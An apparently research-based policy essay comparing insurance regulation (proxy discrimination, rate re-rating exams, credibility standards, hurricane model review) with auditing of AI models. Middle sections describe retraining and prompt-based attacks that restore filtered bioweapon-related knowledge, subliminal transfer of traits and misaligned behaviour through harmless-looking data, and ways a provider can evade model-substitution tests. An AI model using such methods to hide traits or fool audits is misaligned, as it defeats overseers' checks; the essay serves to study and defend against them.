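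Suppose an insurer's customers fall into two equally large groups. Members of one group cost $400 each to insure, and members of the other cost $600. The insurer may not use group membership, but it knows which of two equally large neighbourhoods each customer lives in. The costlier group makes up 20% of customers in the first neighbourhood and 80% in the second. The neighbourhood itself has no effect on costs.

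| Price | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $400 or $600, depending on group | $400 or $600, depending on group |
| Group dropped | 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = $440 | 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 600 = $560 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = $500 | 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = $500 |

Once the insurer drops group membership, the costlier group pays an average of 0.2 × 440 + 0.8 × 560 = $536 and the cheaper group pays $464, so the gap shrinks from $200 to $72. A member of the cheaper group who lives in the second neighbourhood still costs the insurer $400 but now pays $560, although the neighbourhood has no effect on that person's risk.

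Now suppose heavy traffic adds $100 to everyone's costs in the second neighbourhood. With group dropped, the price becomes $440 in the first neighbourhood and $660 in the second. The discrimination-free prices are $500 and $600. They keep the $100 difference that traffic causes and remove the other $120, which comes from who lives where. An auditor who sees only the $220 gap can't tell how much of it traffic causes.

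Lindholm and colleagues give an invented health insurance example in which women have more claims than men, and 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers are women. Dropping sex from the data makes smokers appear to have 30% more claims than non-smokers. The discrimination-free calculation reduces the difference to about 9%, because most of the apparent effect of smoking came from the larger share of women among smokers. The resulting prices bring in slightly too little money, enough to cover 110.77 expected claims instead of 112. The insurer can correct this by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8%.

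This is the averaging used in a partial dependence plot, carried out over the protected characteristic, and it has the same weakness when some combinations of characteristics are missing from the data. If a permitted characteristic is a degree from a girls' college, the insurer has no data on men with that degree and can't calculate the price without making an assumption or dropping the variable.

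The biggest practical obstacle is that the insurer needs to know each customer's protected characteristic, at least in the data it uses to fit the model. To remove the influence of race from a price, the insurer must first estimate how costs vary with race. Many insurers do not collect that information, partly because they are not allowed to use it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses this problem by using protected characteristics in privatized form.

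There is also no agreement that this is the right formula. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a different adjustment, meant to make the premium insensitive to the protected characteristic. In one of its examples, the price for the riskiest customers rises above the best estimate for even the costlier group. A regulator who wants to require proxy-free prices therefore has to choose a definition, and the choice will change what customers pay.

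### The case for accuracy

Insurers can reasonably reply that the price with group dropped is the most accurate prediction they can make from the permitted data, and that replacing $440 and $560 with $500 makes it less accurate. In the example without traffic, charging everyone $500 makes each member of the cheaper group pay $100 too much, which is the cross-subsidy that the rule against unfair discrimination normally prevents.

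A cross-subsidy can also be unstable. If half of the cheaper group leaves for a better deal elsewhere, the average cost of insuring those who remain rises from $500 to about $533. The insurer then has to raise its price, which gives more people a reason to leave. Actuaries call this adverse selection. It is less likely when every company must follow the same rule and the law requires people to buy insurance, as with car insurance in most places.

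Accurate prices can also encourage people to reduce their risk, for instance by driving less. This is a strong argument for pricing by mileage but a weak one for pricing by sex or race, which customers cannot change in response to a premium.

The Michigan insurers defended their rates by saying they accurately reflected local costs. The Markup cites a study by Washington, D.C.'s insurance department that partly supports this kind of argument. The city does not permit insurers to price by territory. Black policyholders there paid more for car insurance from 2019 to 2021, but they also cost insurers more in direct payouts.

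But accuracy can't determine whether a proxy is acceptable, because a legislature that bans a characteristic has usually already accepted some loss of accuracy. The $440 and $560 prices comply if the legislature only wanted to stop companies from openly sorting customers by race, but not if it wanted to stop one group from paying more because of its race.

### From banned inputs to tested outcomes

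Colorado has tried to regulate what models do as well as what goes into them. According to JD Supra, the state's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. Such data include credit scores, shopping patterns and telematics, according to the actuaries' magazine Actuarial Review.

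The state began with governance rules for life insurers, which took effect in November 2023. They require insurers to have a system for managing these risks, including tests for unfair discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the rules to car insurance and health benefit plans from October 2025, with full compliance due by July 2026.

How companies should run the tests and what counts as passing are still unsettled. A draft rule described by the law firm Troutman (2023) would have required life insurers to infer each applicant's race from name and location. The method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), starts with how common each race is among people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts for first name and neighbourhood.

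Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, ignoring other groups, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 2 to 3. If a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 8 to 3. If the applicant's first name is also 1.5 times as common among Black people as among White people, the odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. The calculation assumes that name and neighbourhood are independent within each group.

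Such guesses are useful for comparing large groups but introduce errors. Suppose 80% of the people an auditor labels Black are Black, and so are 10% of those labelled White. If the true average price gap is $100 and the errors are unrelated to price, the auditor will measure a gap of (0.8 − 0.1) × 100 = $70. But in car insurance the errors may well be related to price, because both the method and the insurer use the address. The measured gap could then be too large or too small.

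Colorado had not adopted a testing rule as of June 2026. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but expected descriptions after that. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the June 2026 version drops that expectation and excuses all three kinds of insurer until the state adopts testing rules for them. The other requirements still apply, so a Colorado insurer must have a process for finding unfair discrimination, but five years after the law passed, the state has no numerical standard for judging the result.

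In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, telling insurers not to use outside consumer data or AI systems in underwriting or pricing unless they could show that this was not unlawfully or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer first checks whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, using data it already has or can reasonably infer. If it finds one, it needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and even with that explanation it must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. The letter interprets existing law and appears still to be in effect in 2026. It suggests several statistical measures but does not set a single pass mark.

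New York's second step matters because a price without proxies can still fail an outcome test. With traffic in the second neighbourhood, the discrimination-free prices were $500 and $600. At those prices, the costlier group pays $580 on average and the cheaper group $520, because more of the costlier group live in the neighbourhood with traffic. A rule that required equal averages would reject these prices.

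*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version of this. In its example, the protected characteristic adds nothing to what the permitted ones reveal about claims, so there is no proxy effect to remove. The natural price still fails all three of the most common group fairness tests. The first requires that prices not depend on group, the second requires this only among people with the same claims, and the third requires that claims not depend on group among people who pay the same price. Two companies using the same formula could get different results on the first test because their customers differ. A failed outcome test is therefore a good reason to demand an explanation, but not to reject a model automatically.

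### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers of frontier AI models also restrict inputs, mainly by removing material from the training text so that the model doesn't learn, for example, how to make a biological weapon. If this worked completely, evaluators would have less need to search for prompts that extract such information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test the idea. They made a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which removed about half of them. The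 filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer on the original four-choice test would have scored 46%, so they also made two versions that were harder to guess. On one of these, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

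O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the relevant biology. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. They think assembling good training material may be harder for an attacker than running the training, since the test and dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

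The protection failed when the missing information was supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the abstract.

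A pricing model with no field for sex can't look up the customer's sex, but a frontier model with a search tool can retrieve a document that its developer removed from the training data. So even for a filtered model, it matters which connected software a certificate covers. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with such a tool could often search without the model, so the added danger may be limited.

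Filtering has an advantage over bans on insurance inputs. Sex correlates with occupation, car, spending and much else, but the details of a laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering works for precise knowledge but has not worked well for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. But their models were far weaker than current frontier models, and an experiment of this size can't rule out that a much more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from general science.

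Small fragments of text matter even when the goal is to filter out knowledge. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on English documents and later found that it had learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

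Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology, and the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. These results are encouraging, but medicine is a much broader subject than weapons-related biology, and even the largest model was small.

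A reviewer would at least need to know what a developer had removed, just as an insurance regulator would not accept an insurer's statement that it had left out "some sensitive variables." O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, several frontier developers mentioned filtering but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

### Traits that pass through numbers

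Filtering depends on a reader or classifier being able to recognise the unwanted material. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that this can fail when one AI model writes training data for another. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour can also pass through harmless-looking data. The teacher determined the direction of the change, and the data determined how strong it was.

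Researchers have since disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the computation needed for training by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one set-up, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training and 13% when given none, compared with a starting rate of 9%.

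Later work overturned the main conclusion. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the learning rate separately for each version of the method. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But the effect also appeared under full training when they used far more data. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights made the transfer stronger. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that also process images, where it again grew with the amount of data.

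Cloud and colleagues had concluded that teacher and student must start from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions among small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from two different model families, 14% did, and the typical increase was 2.5 points. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the risk by using an unrelated teacher, but can't assume the risk is gone.

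Tang and colleagues also found part of the mechanism, which looks much like an ordinary proxy. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. The frequency of certain numbers can carry a preference for an animal, just as a neighbourhood can reveal a customer's group. No single number looks suspicious, so an auditor would need to compare the numbers with an unbiased teacher's to notice the difference, much as an insurer needs data on race to measure a proxy for race.

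The two cases differ in why the information gets through. A pricing model uses a proxy because it improves the prediction of claims, so an auditor who has the claims and the protected characteristic can measure how much the proxy contributes. A student model's preference for cats does not improve its performance on the number task. The preference is a side effect of imitating the teacher, and the auditor may not know which trait to look for. The discrimination-free price, which is calculated by averaging over a known characteristic with a few possible values, also has no known equivalent for student models.

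The check on sub-models is the insurance practice that carries over best. Just as an insurance reviewer can ask which vendor produced a score, a reviewer of an AI model can ask the developer which models wrote, selected or graded its training data, and what is known about their behaviour. Reading the data alone would not reveal a teacher model's preference, but a reviewer who knew which model was the teacher would at least know which traits to test for in the student.

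## Checking that the model in use is the model that was approved

An approved rating plan protects customers only if the insurer charges the prices in it. An insurer can charge different prices by accident, for example when a programmer loads an old table of base rates. State insurance departments look for such errors in market conduct examinations, in which they inspect a sample of an insurer's files to see how it treated its customers.

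### Re-rating a sample of policies

To check prices, examiners draw a random sample from the policies an insurer sold over some period. For each policy, they take the customer's details from the file, look up the rating plan in force on the date of sale, and calculate the premium themselves. They count how many premiums differ from what the customer paid and check whether the error rate is within a tolerance.

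The size of a mismatch often points to its cause. The driver in the first section's small rating plan should pay $1,155, which includes a territory multiplier of 1.10. If the insurer charged $1,050, its software probably left out the territory multiplier, because $1,155 is exactly 1.10 times $1,050.

The NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook*, the manual for these examinations, has long set benchmark error rates of 7% for claims handling and 10% for most other practices. Samples of ordinary size can check these limits only roughly. If a department cites an insurer for 10 or more errors in a sample of 100 policies, a company that gets 10% of all its policies wrong avoids a citation about 45% of the time, and one that gets 15% wrong avoids it about 5% of the time.

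Some states are stricter about prices. In a report on an examination that ended in January 2013, the North Carolina Department of Insurance listed its own limits, which started at 0% for several categories, including certain uses of forms and rates. A limit of zero makes sense for prices because software repeats errors, so one wrong premium in a sample of 100 may mean that thousands of other customers paid a wrong premium for the same reason.

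### What examiners have found

A North Carolina case shows how a small sample can lead to a large correction. Insurance Journal's *Members, Universal Pay Fines, $2.6 Million in Refunds After NC Conduct Report* (2025) describes an examination of two Auto Club Group subsidiaries, covering July 2019 to June 2022. In 30 policies, 30% of one sample, the companies had charged more than the state's applicable rates without notifying the customer. The state's insurance department told the companies to audit themselves. They found 6,996 policies with the same fault and refunded almost $2.3 million including interest, an average of about $324.

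The same examiners found 56 undercharges and four overcharges in home insurance. In 47 policies, the companies had priced an endorsement, an optional addition to the policy, without including the cost of higher limits for the home's contents. So many identical omissions suggest a fault in the rating software. Since most of the errors favoured customers, complaints were unlikely to reveal them.

Two other insurers, Safeco and American States, used the wrong editions of their state's approved base rates and miscalculated a surcharge based on driving record, according to Insurance Journal (2011). They overcharged 2,462 policyholders and refunded $631,000.

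The error rate alone can understate the harm, because a mismatch of $3 counts as much as one of $3,000. Claims Journal (2009) reported that the West Virginia insurer BrickStreet stayed within the tolerance on every claims-handling standard but had misapplied its approved underwriting and rating rules. The state ordered it to refund $18.1 million to more than 6,000 policyholders, roughly $3,000 each.

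### When a changed model must go back to the regulator

A customer's premium can change while the plan stays the same, such as when the customer turns 25. But if an insurer retrains its model on new claims and the multiplier for young drivers falls from 1.40 to 1.36, the plan has changed. The insurer then has to file the new plan under its state's rules. In states that require filings, an insurer can't update its pricing model daily unless it files each day's version.

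Checking this is harder when the insurer's model uses a vendor's sub-model. Suppose a vendor recalibrates its credit score and the same customer's score falls from 720 to 690. The insurer's manual is unchanged, but the customer's price may rise. If the filing identifies the version of the score, an examiner can see that the insurer is no longer using that version. If the filing names only the vendor, the examiner may miss the change.

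Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told state regulators in August 2026 that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). He described "revalidation triggers", which are changes chosen in advance that will lead to another review. But an insurer can apply a trigger only if it hears about the change, and Imsirovic warned that testing rights and notice of updates can be hard to get from vendors.

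In a use-and-file state, the approved price can also differ from the one already in use. Liberty Mutual owed $5.2 million in refunds, credits and interest to more than 46,000 car insurance customers in Florida, according to Insurance Journal's *Liberty Mutual's Angle on $4.7M Refund Differs Slightly from Florida Regulators'* (2024). Regulators attributed the refunds to a market conduct examination. The company said the state had confirmed its use-and-file rates with some modifications, so it had to return part of the premiums. On either account, the state could let the insurer charge its rates before approval because it could order refunds later.

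### The NAIC's AI questionnaire

Re-rating requires a plan that an examiner can recompute. Insurers also use AI to handle claims, detect fraud and choose whom to advertise to, but they usually have no filed formula for those decisions. State regulators are developing a common set of questions about all these uses, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (AIRES). They renamed it from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), which notes that AIRES is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law.

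The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, in its fifth version, has four optional parts:

| Exhibit | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses in each part of the business, and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact |
| B | How it governs AI, including the board's role, testing procedures and oversight of vendors |
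| C | For each high-risk model, the version number, purpose, limitations, testing and monitoring, date of the last test and any regulatory action |
| D | Which of 25 kinds of data its models use, and where the data come from |

This questionnaire is mostly about governance. Regulators ask how and when the insurer tested a model, but do not run the model or check its outputs. The insurer also sets the criteria for which models count as high-risk. An insurer could answer every question truthfully and still charge premiums calculated from the wrong edition of its base rates. The answers are more useful for deciding where to send examiners, and the NAIC tells regulators to use them when planning an examination.

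Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the questionnaire in March 2026. Most chose between one and ten insurers, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Some states used the questions in a formal examination and others sent them as a survey. By late May, the states had found that AI use varied widely between insurers and that some questions and definitions needed clarifying. The fifth version of the questionnaire clarifies terms such as "materiality" and changes how insurers report GLMs. Regulators planned two rounds of public comment and then a vote on a seventh version at the NAIC's fall meeting.

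*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that trade groups had heavily criticized the pilot before it began. One comment letter collected by the NAIC suggested leaving the data elements in Exhibit D to a working group on privacy. In March, a representative of property and casualty insurers asked whether answers would remain confidential. Officials from Pennsylvania and Iowa replied that they would use legal powers that keep the answers confidential. This should make insurers more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a regulator was right to be satisfied.

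Connecticut may go further, with a proposal for ongoing testing of insurers' AI. Insurers there would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized actions by AI, Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. Ongoing tests could catch a model that changes between examinations, but if insurers run the tests themselves, the state will still depend on their account of the results. California is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 its insurance department asked insurers for information about their use of AI, invited public input and planned a workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

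### Whether an AI provider serves the model it advertises

Businesses usually use a frontier AI model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their prompts to the provider's computers and returns the answers. The businesses can't see which model produced those answers. A provider could save money by substituting a smaller model, or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing its weights with fewer digits.

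*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Substitution can also invalidate evaluations, because a researcher who tests a model through another company's API may have tested a different one.

An examiner who re-rates a policy knows there is a single correct premium. An AI model's answers vary, so a tester has to compare many answers from the API with many from a reference copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The tester chooses a function k that scores how similar two texts are, then calculates:

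MMD² = average k(reference, reference) + average k(API, API) − 2 × average k(reference, API)

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and k is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 if they differ. The reference model answers "blue" 60% of the time and "red" 40% of the time, and the API does the opposite. Two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and so do two API answers. One answer from each source matches with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. MMD² is 0.52 + 0.52 − 0.96 = 0.08. It would be zero if the sources behaved identically. Small samples differ by chance, so the tester also compares the reference model with itself to see how large an MMD² chance alone can produce.

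The test had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried, using an average of 10 answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one provider's interface to one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights of all four models, and 11 of the endpoints gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's weights.

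### Allowing for honest differences

A different distribution of answers does not prove that a provider cheated. A common cause is a change in temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. If a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 80% and 20% at the standard temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. The weights are the same, but a strict test of equality would detect a difference.

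Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for legitimate differences in how a model is set up. They first find one effective temperature that accounts for overall shifts in the answers, then count the answers that still look atypical for the reference model. They compare this count with the counts from a range of legitimate set-ups.

Counting atypical answers helps detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are atypical, rising to 2% in the most unusual honest set-up, while 40% of the cheaper model's answers are. If the provider sends one request in ten to the cheaper model, the atypical share becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. In 300 requests, the tester should see about 15 atypical answers, compared with 6 from the most unusual honest set-up. An average over all 300 answers might hardly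 change, because nine out of ten are genuine.

In tests on real providers of two model families, Mei and colleagues detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. The test met their false-alarm criterion at all 26 plain honest endpoints. This is encouraging, but by the formula for clean tests, 26 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% among similar endpoints.

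The method also needs a reference copy of the model to score the answers, and outsiders have one only when the developer publishes the weights. For a closed model, an evaluator can save the answers from the original evaluation and compare later answers with them. This can reveal a change, but not whether the model originally tested was the one advertised.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how a dishonest provider can evade detection by recognising benchmark questions and sending them to the correct model, or by randomly mixing answers from two models. Rare substitution is hard to catch even without these methods. If a provider swaps the model for one request in 1,000, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one substituted answer.

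### What counts as the same model

In principle, the rating plan and its sub-models contain everything that determines a filed premium. An AI product, however, can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. The company may rewrite the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before the user's message), loosen a safety filter, or let the model send emails when it could previously only draft them.

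Giving a model more computing power when it is used can matter just as much. Imsirovic told the regulators about tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which frontier models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Raising the models' token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved their performance by 59%, with no retraining. He concluded that "approving the model may not be the same as approving the deployment."

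Comparing short answers would probably miss a larger budget or a new permission to send emails, but it might flag a new system prompt that only makes the model more polite. Identity tests are therefore good at catching a provider that swaps the weights, but much worse at detecting whether a certified product has become more dangerous.

The product's name is not much help either, because the misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues measured shifted even within a single GPT-5 release. A certificate that named only "GPT-5.4" would cover a product whose behaviour could change.

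### Applying the insurance checks to AI

The version records used in insurance carry over to AI models almost unchanged. A developer could record which weights, system prompt, filters, tools and computing limits it used and when. To identify the weights without revealing them, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if a single digit of the file did. But an insurer can have the correct edition of its rates on file and still charge from another, so someone also has to check the developer's records against the system in use.

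The rule that an insurer must refile when it changes a price needs more adaptation, because nearly every update to an AI model changes some of its answers and a reviewer could not examine every update. Flex rating, which lets insurers make changes within a set band without approval, is a better guide. New weights, or new powers to act outside the conversation, could require a fresh review. After revising a system prompt, the developer could rerun an agreed set of tests and return to the reviewer only if the failure rate rose above a limit. Imsirovic similarly argues that insurers' AI agents should need a higher level of approval to issue a payment than to look something up.

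The developer would have to measure each change against the certified version. If five updates in a row each raise the failure rate by 10%, each increase looks small, but the final rate is about 1.6 times the original (1.1⁵). Measuring small changes in rare failures would also take many tests.

Unlike API tests, sampled re-runs check work that was done before the sample was chosen. An insurance examiner picks from policies the company has already sold, so the company couldn't have known which ones would be checked. An AI examiner could likewise draw a random sample from a provider's records of real conversations. Reproducing the recorded answers exactly would rarely work, because the provider would have to save the random choices and recreate the original software conditions. The examiner could instead give the evaluated model the same system prompt, conversation and tool results, and calculate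 how likely it would be to give each recorded answer.

To make this possible, developers would have to keep complete records and old versions of their models, and the examiner would need legal authority to read private conversations. Developers have reasons to resist both, and deleting records quickly protects users' privacy. An examiner could reduce the conflict by working on the developer's premises and reading conversations with identifying details removed. The examiner would then need some assurance that the developer had not also removed inconvenient conversations.

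The timing of insurance examinations is the part least suited to AI. The two North Carolina companies signed their settlement in April 2025, nearly three years after the end of the period examined. Refunds with interest can largely make up for an overcharge that old. But if a provider weakens a model's safeguards and the model gives someone instructions for a weapon, nobody can take the instructions back. An AI examiner would therefore have to sample conversations continuously and be able to order a version out of service within hours.

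## Checking predictions against claims, and what regulators do when claims are too few

Re-rating a policy can show that an insurer charged the price it filed, but not that the price was right. Insurers and regulators have to wait for claims to check that. Suppose a pricing model predicts 1,000 claims a year from drivers under 25, and they file 1,200. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the extra 200 claims are strong evidence that the model underestimates how many claims young drivers file. If its predictions for older drivers were right and the average claim cost what the model expected, the insurer should raise its multiplier for young drivers from 1.40 to 1.68 in its next filing.

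This record of claims, called the loss experience, makes it less risky to approve an ordinary pricing model. If a department approves a flawed one, the claims usually reveal the flaw within a few years, and until then customers pay somewhat wrong prices. But the same 20% excess would be very weak evidence of a flaw if the model had predicted 10 claims and 12 had arrived. Actuaries therefore need a rule for how many claims are enough.

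### The 1,082-claim standard

Actuaries call a body of data fully credible when they are willing to rely on it alone. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of a free actuarial textbook, derives the classical test. Suppose an actuary wants the observed number of claims to fall within 5% of the expected number, μ, at least 90% of the time. If claims happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of √μ. For large μ the distribution is close to a bell curve, and 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The 5% margin must be at least that wide:

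0.05 × μ ≥ 1.645 × √μ, so √μ ≥ 1.645/0.05 = 32.9, and μ ≥ 32.9² ≈ 1,082

If one car in 20 has a claim each year, an insurer needs about 21,600 car-years to reach about 1,080 claims. A car-year is one car insured for one year.

The figure of 1,082 depends on the chosen margin of error and confidence level, neither of which follows from theory. An actuary who wants to be within 2.5% needs four times as many claims, while one who accepts 7.5% but wants 95% confidence needs only 683. The standard covers only how often claims happen. To estimate their total cost, the actuary multiplies the required number of claims by 1 + (s/m)², where m is the average size of a claim and s is the standard deviation. If s is twice m, the requirement rises fivefold, to about 5,400 claims.

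With fewer claims, the actuary mixes the insurer's own data with another estimate, such as the current rate or the average for a larger group:

estimate = Z × own data + (1 − Z) × other estimate, where Z = √(n/1,082)

Suppose a territory has had 270 claims, which indicate a cost of $900 per car, while the current rate assumes $700. The weight on the data, Z, is √(270/1,082), or about 0.5, so the estimate is $800. The formula uses a square root because random error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of claims. With a quarter of the 1,082 claims required for full weight, the random error is twice as large, and halving the weight brings the error's effect on the estimate back to what the actuary would accept at the full standard.

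This rule keeps prices stable but does not necessarily give the most accurate estimate. Another method, Bühlmann credibility, sets Z = n/(n + K), where n is the number of years of data. K is the typical random variation within one group of customers divided by the variation in true costs between groups. If groups differ widely, K is small and the actuary trusts each group's own record sooner. Both methods need a sensible second estimate, so they help little when an actuary has too few claims and no reliable substitute for them.

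### Why claims cannot test a hurricane model

One driver's crash doesn't make a crash in the next town more likely, but a single hurricane can damage 100,000 homes in a day. An insurer can learn a lot about that storm from the claims, but almost nothing about how often such storms occur. To estimate their frequency to the usual standard, it would need to count 1,082 storms rather than 1,082 claims. If a storm hits the region every 20 years on average, that would take more than 21,000 years.

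Insurers instead use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms. One part of each model generates storms and their winds, another estimates the damage those winds do to buildings, and a third calculates what the insurer pays after deductibles.

A simple example shows why claims records are a weak test. Each year, a $300,000 house has a 2% chance of a storm that causes $60,000 of damage and a 0.2% chance of one that causes $240,000. The average yearly loss is 0.02 × 60,000 + 0.002 × 240,000 = $1,680. If the stronger storm is really twice as likely, the average is $2,160, or 29% higher. Yet the chance of seeing no stronger storm in 20 years is 96% in the first case and 92% in the second, so 20 years of claims could hardly show whether a price based on the lower figure was adequate.

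### How Florida reviews a hurricane model

In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel of experts, to decide which models insurers may rely on. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the whole procedure. The panel has 12 seats, reserved for professors in relevant fields, actuaries, the state's insurance consumer advocate and officials from public bodies. In their home insurance filings, insurers must use methods or models the commission has accepted, and they may not adjust the results.

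The Commission first publishes the standards a model must meet, which it revises every odd-numbered year. The 2025 edition has 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how wind damages buildings), actuarial and computer-related. Two of the new standards deal with AI, including its use in writing the model's software. Developers had a year to prepare and had to notify the Commission by November 2026. They must explain, with evidence, how the model meets each standard, and have experts in each field sign certifications.

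The submission includes the results of prescribed test runs. Every developer calculates losses for the same portfolio of insured homes, which comes from a state fund that reimburses insurers after hurricanes. Other runs use invented buildings. One is a wooden house from 1980 with a gable roof, small nails and unprotected windows. A stronger one from 2007 has a hip roof, larger nails, metal straps between roof and walls, and protected openings. Engineers know which house should lose more, even though nobody knows the true average yearly loss for either. In another set, the deductible rises in steps from zero to $10,000, and the insurer's loss should fall at each step. These runs work like test quotes in matched pairs, except that the expected direction of the difference comes from engineering and arithmetic. The standards also require developers to compare their models with the losses from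 past hurricanes.

Between January and April 2027, specialists from the Commission's Professional Team are due to visit the developers. The team has 11 contracted members who cover meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing. They inspect data and code, question the people responsible for each component, and supervise live tests run by the developer. The live tests are meant to stop a developer from recalibrating a model just to produce good results. If the team finds that a model fails a standard, it reports the failure but may not tell the developer how to fix it.

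The visits also let reviewers see trade secrets. Developers had refused to discuss these at the Commission's public meetings, where competitors could listen, but were willing to reveal everything if it stayed under their control. The reviewers therefore read the secret material at the company and delete their notes before leaving. If the team and the company disagree about whether a passage in the team's report is secret, staff seal it in an envelope and open it only at a closed meeting. Commission members see and discuss trade secrets at that meeting, but must vote in public.

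A model passes the review only if a majority votes for it on every standard. If it fails, the developer has 30 days to appeal. If the appeal also fails, the developer must wait for the next revision of the standards. An acceptance letter names the version of the model, the software platform and the settings that insurers may use. Acceptance under the 2025 standards expires on November 1, 2029.

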